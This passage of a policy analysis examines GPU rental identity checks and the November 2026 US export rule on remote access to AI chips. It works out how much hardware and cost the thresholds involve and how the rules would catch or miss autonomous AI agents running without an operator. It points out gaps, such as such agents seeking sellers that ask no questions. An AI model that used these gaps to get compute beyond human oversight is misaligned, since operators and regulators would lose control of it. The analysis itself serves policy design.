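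If providers opened one million new GPU accounts a year, checking them by hand would cost $39 million and take about 333,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 170 people. If 50 of those accounts belonged to agents with no operator and the checks stopped every one, the cost would be $780,000 per agent stopped. Software could do most checks for much less, but software that compares a photograph with an identity document also makes mistakes, and people would have to handle the difficult cases. Whether the checks are worth the money depends mainly on how many such agents there are and how much harm they do, and there is little evidence on either.

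Delay may matter more to customers than the fee. People rent GPUs by the hour partly because they can start at once, and a check that needs an employee could take a day. In the draft, the government asked for views on whether customers should be able to use an account before the provider finished verifying them. A reasonable compromise would be to let new customers start with an ordinary small server and give them GPUs once they passed. A student would wait a day at most for GPUs, but an agent with no operator would also have a machine to run on in the meantime.

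A universal check would also collect far more personal data than Egan and Heim's scheme, which would record the home addresses and identity numbers of the people behind a handful of companies. Checking every rental would create similar files on hobbyists, students and researchers, some of whom, such as those working on censorship in their own countries, have good reasons not to give their names. Thieves would have a strong motive to steal these files. The draft rule would have required providers to store the records securely and limit which employees could see them. It also left out national identity numbers because the department thought verifying them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

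Some honest customers would fail the check or give up. The draft would have required providers to have a way to help legitimate customers they couldn't verify, but an appeal takes time, and a small customer may go elsewhere. If 2% of the million customers in the example left, and each would have spent $50 a month, providers would lose $12 million a year in sales. The loss would probably be greater for small GPU clouds, whose customers often choose them because sign-up is easy.

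A less burdensome option is to use a delay that already exists. AWS gives new accounts a GPU quota of zero, so a customer who wants a GPU there already has to request one. Providers could verify identity only when a customer makes this request. They could also ask the account holder to confirm every month that they still wanted the machine, much like a monthly renewal of payment mandates. This would catch an agent whose operator had lost interest, which no identity check at sign-up can do. A know-your-agent check could also identify the agent making the request and the limits it must work within. None of these measures would affect an agent that never asks for a GPU.

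## The US rule on remote access to AI chips of November 2026

The US rule that followed the 2024 draft also relies on customer checks, but it applies to data centres outside the United States and makes the checks part of buying American AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, put the text on public display on 16 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

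The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent "certain foreign actors" from using computing power based on US technology to threaten US security. It names risks such as weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The summary of the rule doesn't mention autonomous agents. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, presented the rule as a measure against China in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

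### Renting chips that the customer couldn't buy

In October 2023 the Bureau extended its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China to cover chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not specify whether this included renting out a chip in Malaysia to a Chinese company. Demand for the chips rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres served Chinese customers remotely. Some of the chips probably also went on to China illegally.

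The Bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Bureau's reasoning that a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The chip stays in the data centre, and the customer only uses it remotely. The new rule therefore applies to the exported chip and restricts what a data centre may later use it for.

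### When a supplier needs a licence

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, the US measure of chip performance). Companies are covered if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable.

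Suppose a data centre in Japan orders 2,000 H100s. The supplier has to ask how the data centre checks its customers and whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. If companies from those countries will use more than 12 million TPP, the supplier must apply for a licence, which the Bureau will consider case by case. If the data centre refuses to answer, or doesn't know, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier can overcome this presumption only by resolving the doubt before the sale.

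Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains, helps to train or merely provides a model for a Chinese company. The Japanese data centre's operator might therefore have to ask a customer in Singapore whom it works for. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips between two linked sites.

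The duty continues after the sale. If the data centre has only Japanese customers when the chips arrive and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the Bureau treats the new use as a transfer, and the data centre must obtain a licence for it, even if it bought the chips second-hand. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

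Data centres that already supplied such companies with a "significant volume" of computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that applying by then isn't enough, and that the rule doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose. WilmerHale think the Bureau probably means the 12 million threshold.

The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exemption for data centres that already serve such systems. An AI agent wouldn't qualify, because the exemption excludes systems that generate new content.

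### How much hardware 12 million TPP is

TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed, but TPP excludes the shortcut for data containing many zeros that the higher speed relies on. National Law Review uses the same figure of 15,832. The figure is also consistent with a January 2025 White House statement that equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs, or about 15,800 each.

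The number of H100s at the threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre could give Chinese companies access to up to 757 H100s without needing a licence under this control. The table uses National Law Review's estimates for the newer chips.

| Hardware | Total TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 15,832 | 0.13% |
| Eight H100s | 126,656 | 1.1% |
| 16 H100s, enough for Kimi K2 at 8 bits | 253,312 | 2.1% |
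| Eight B300s | 432,000 | 3.6% |
| One rack of 72 GB300 chips | 3,888,000 | 32% |
| 758 H100s | 12,000,656 | Just over 100% |

At $1.60 per GPU-hour, 757 H100s cost about $1,200 an hour, or $10.6 million a year. Running at 40% of full speed, they could perform about 10^25 operations in a year, roughly half the number commonly estimated for training GPT-4. The threshold is low enough to slow down a Chinese company that wants to train a leading model abroad. It still allows models to be run on a large scale, since 757 H100s could hold 47 copies of Kimi K2, each serving many agents at once.

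Unlike the training thresholds in earlier proposals, TPP measures how much hardware a customer can use at once. An agent with one eight-GPU machine would therefore never get above 1.1% of the new threshold, however long it ran, while a Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for one hour, for about $1,280, would apparently exceed it.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the rule doesn't settle whether a data centre must add up the chips used by unrelated companies from the listed countries. If it must, 95 Chinese start-ups with one eight-GPU machine each would together exceed the threshold. Otherwise, the data centre could ignore all of them, because each would use only about 1% of the threshold. Katten advise data centres to track computing power for each group of related customers, which fits counting unrelated companies separately.

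### The five countries and the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to prohibited users. The 12 million threshold does not apply to these shipments, and the licence is required regardless of who will rent the chips. Such licences were already required for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

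In the five countries, a recipient headquartered in the United States, or with a US parent, doesn't need a licence if the supplier sends the Bureau monthly reports. A Malaysian GPU cloud therefore needs a licence for a machine that an American competitor in the same country can receive without one. This may leave more of the region's new chips with large US providers, which tend to have established sign-up checks and quotas. It could also raise rental prices at local firms, including for customers with no connection to China.

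The same document formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It would have exempted chips for close allies and capped the computing power going to many other countries. The Bureau never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't, but left the text in the regulations for another 18 months.

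The old rule would have let a buyer of any nationality outside the embargoed countries receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The new threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half that, but it applies only to the computing power a data centre provides to companies from the listed countries. A French data centre with only European customers can now buy far more than 12 million TPP without a licence.

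According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau kept parts of the older framework, including an exception for companies that develop and manufacture advanced chips and the worldwide reach of its rule on chips made abroad with US technology. It removed the controls on model weights, but these had never covered openly published weights, the ones an agent could most easily run for itself.

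### Whether the Bureau has the authority

WilmerHale doubts that the Bureau has the legal power to do all this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports of goods, software and technology, and the Bureau had said that renting out computing power involved none of these. The Remote Access Security Act would change the law to cover remote access explicitly. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November. The Bureau had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power.

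The Bureau could answer that it isn't regulating a service. Export rules have long allowed it to refuse a licence because of how a buyer will use an item, and they count a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. An agency can also ask Congress for clearer powers while believing its existing ones are enough.

This answer works best for new sales, where a supplier ships a chip and the Bureau asks what it is for. It is much weaker for chips already in a data centre, because the rule treats them as transferred when a different customer logs in, even though the chips and their owner stay the same. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't say which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would be exceptions to.

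The Bureau also claims that some remote access has been illegal since 2023. Holland & Knight quote its view that the words "for an entity" always covered chips whose main remote user was a company from a listed country. A main user is one that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The Bureau tells companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call its claims about past arrangements contestable, and National Law Review openly mocks a prohibition that companies learned of three years late.

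The 50% test could matter for small rentals because, as quoted, it has no minimum size. If a seller owned 15 H100s and a Chinese company used eight of them, the company would be the main user, even though eight H100s amount to only 1.1% of the 12 million threshold. If the company rented eight H100s from a large data centre instead, it would be far below both limits.

WilmerHale infers that there was also disagreement inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. (An executive order made "Super Intelligence" the government's new term for AI.) Even if a court struck down the part about installed chips, suppliers would still have to ask about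 a data centre's customers before selling it new chips.

### Effects on agents

Under the rule, an agent's nationality is that of the company that runs it. If a Canadian company ran a million agents on 10,000 H100s in Norway for its own purposes, the 12 million threshold wouldn't apply. A Chinese company running one agent on eight H100s would be about 99% below the threshold. An agent with no operator isn't a company and has no headquarters, so the rule doesn't restrict it directly.

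Lowering the threshold would help little here, as with the training thresholds. The Bureau would have to cut it by a factor of about 95 to cover a single machine with eight H100s, and the rule would still miss every agent whose operator is based elsewhere.

The customer checks may matter more, though this is an inference from the duties the rule imposes, and the Bureau's summary doesn't give it as a purpose. Katten advises data centres to find out who ultimately owns their customers, ask what the computing power is for, ban resale to companies from the listed countries, and reserve the right to audit customers or cut them off. A data centre that did this for every GPU customer would know whom to contact if an agent caused trouble, and an agent with no operator couldn't answer the questions truthfully.

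How suppliers read the rule will partly determine whether data centres ask every customer about ownership. The rule directs suppliers to find out whether "any data center customers" have owners in the listed countries, with no exception for small accounts. A cautious supplier might insist on checks for everyone, but a data centre could argue that it only needs to show that its unverified customers can never use more than 757 H100s in total. A data centre with 5,000 H100s could then leave about 15% of them open to anonymous customers, enough for more than 90 eight-GPU machines.

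Cost is unlikely to be the deciding factor for a data centre of that size. At the Bureau's earlier estimate of $39 per identity check, checking 1,000 customers would cost $39,000, which renting out 5,000 H100s brings in in about five hours. Tracing the owners of a foreign company takes longer than checking a person's passport, but few students or hobbyists have a parent company, so that step would rarely apply to them.

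A seller that takes stablecoins without asking for a name can't show that its customers aren't Chinese companies. If it runs a large GPU data centre abroad, its chip supplier may have to presume that they are and refuse to sell it more chips without a licence. The seller could keep renting out the chips it has unless it learned of a prohibited use, so the rule would mainly affect it when it wanted to expand. A small seller with 100 H100s in total couldn't provide 12 million TPP, although the 50% test might still matter to its supplier.

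The rule could also affect agents that call a hosted model, because it covers companies that provide models to customers in the listed countries. A model host that rents 1,000 H100s in Singapore might have to ask where its customers are headquartered, even if they only send it text. The effect depends on how much of a shared cluster counts as serving one customer. If the whole cluster counts, one small Chinese account could create a licence problem, and the host would have good reason to check every customer. If only the customer's share of the work counts, hardly any single agent would create one. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that customers often share machines and that work moves between sites, so measuring those shares would be difficult.

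The new control doesn't cover chips inside the United States because nobody has exported them, according to National Law Review. The 2024 draft was almost the reverse, as it would have applied mainly to providers in the United States. If the Commerce Department also completed that draft, an agent with no operator would face questions from many large GPU sellers in the United States and abroad. With only the November rule in force, the agent could still look for a US seller that doesn't ask questions.

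The questions also concern who owns the customer, not who supervises its AI agents. A data centre may learn that a Dutch company with Dutch owners rents a machine for customer service, but not that the employee who set up the agent left months ago.

The Bureau could get more useful information without changing the threshold. Every chip shipment to a local GPU cloud in the five countries now needs a licence, and the Bureau could require, as a licence condition, that the cloud regularly ask account holders to confirm that they still want their machines. That would use a power meant for national security to regulate ordinary account management, when the Bureau's authority over remote access is already in doubt.
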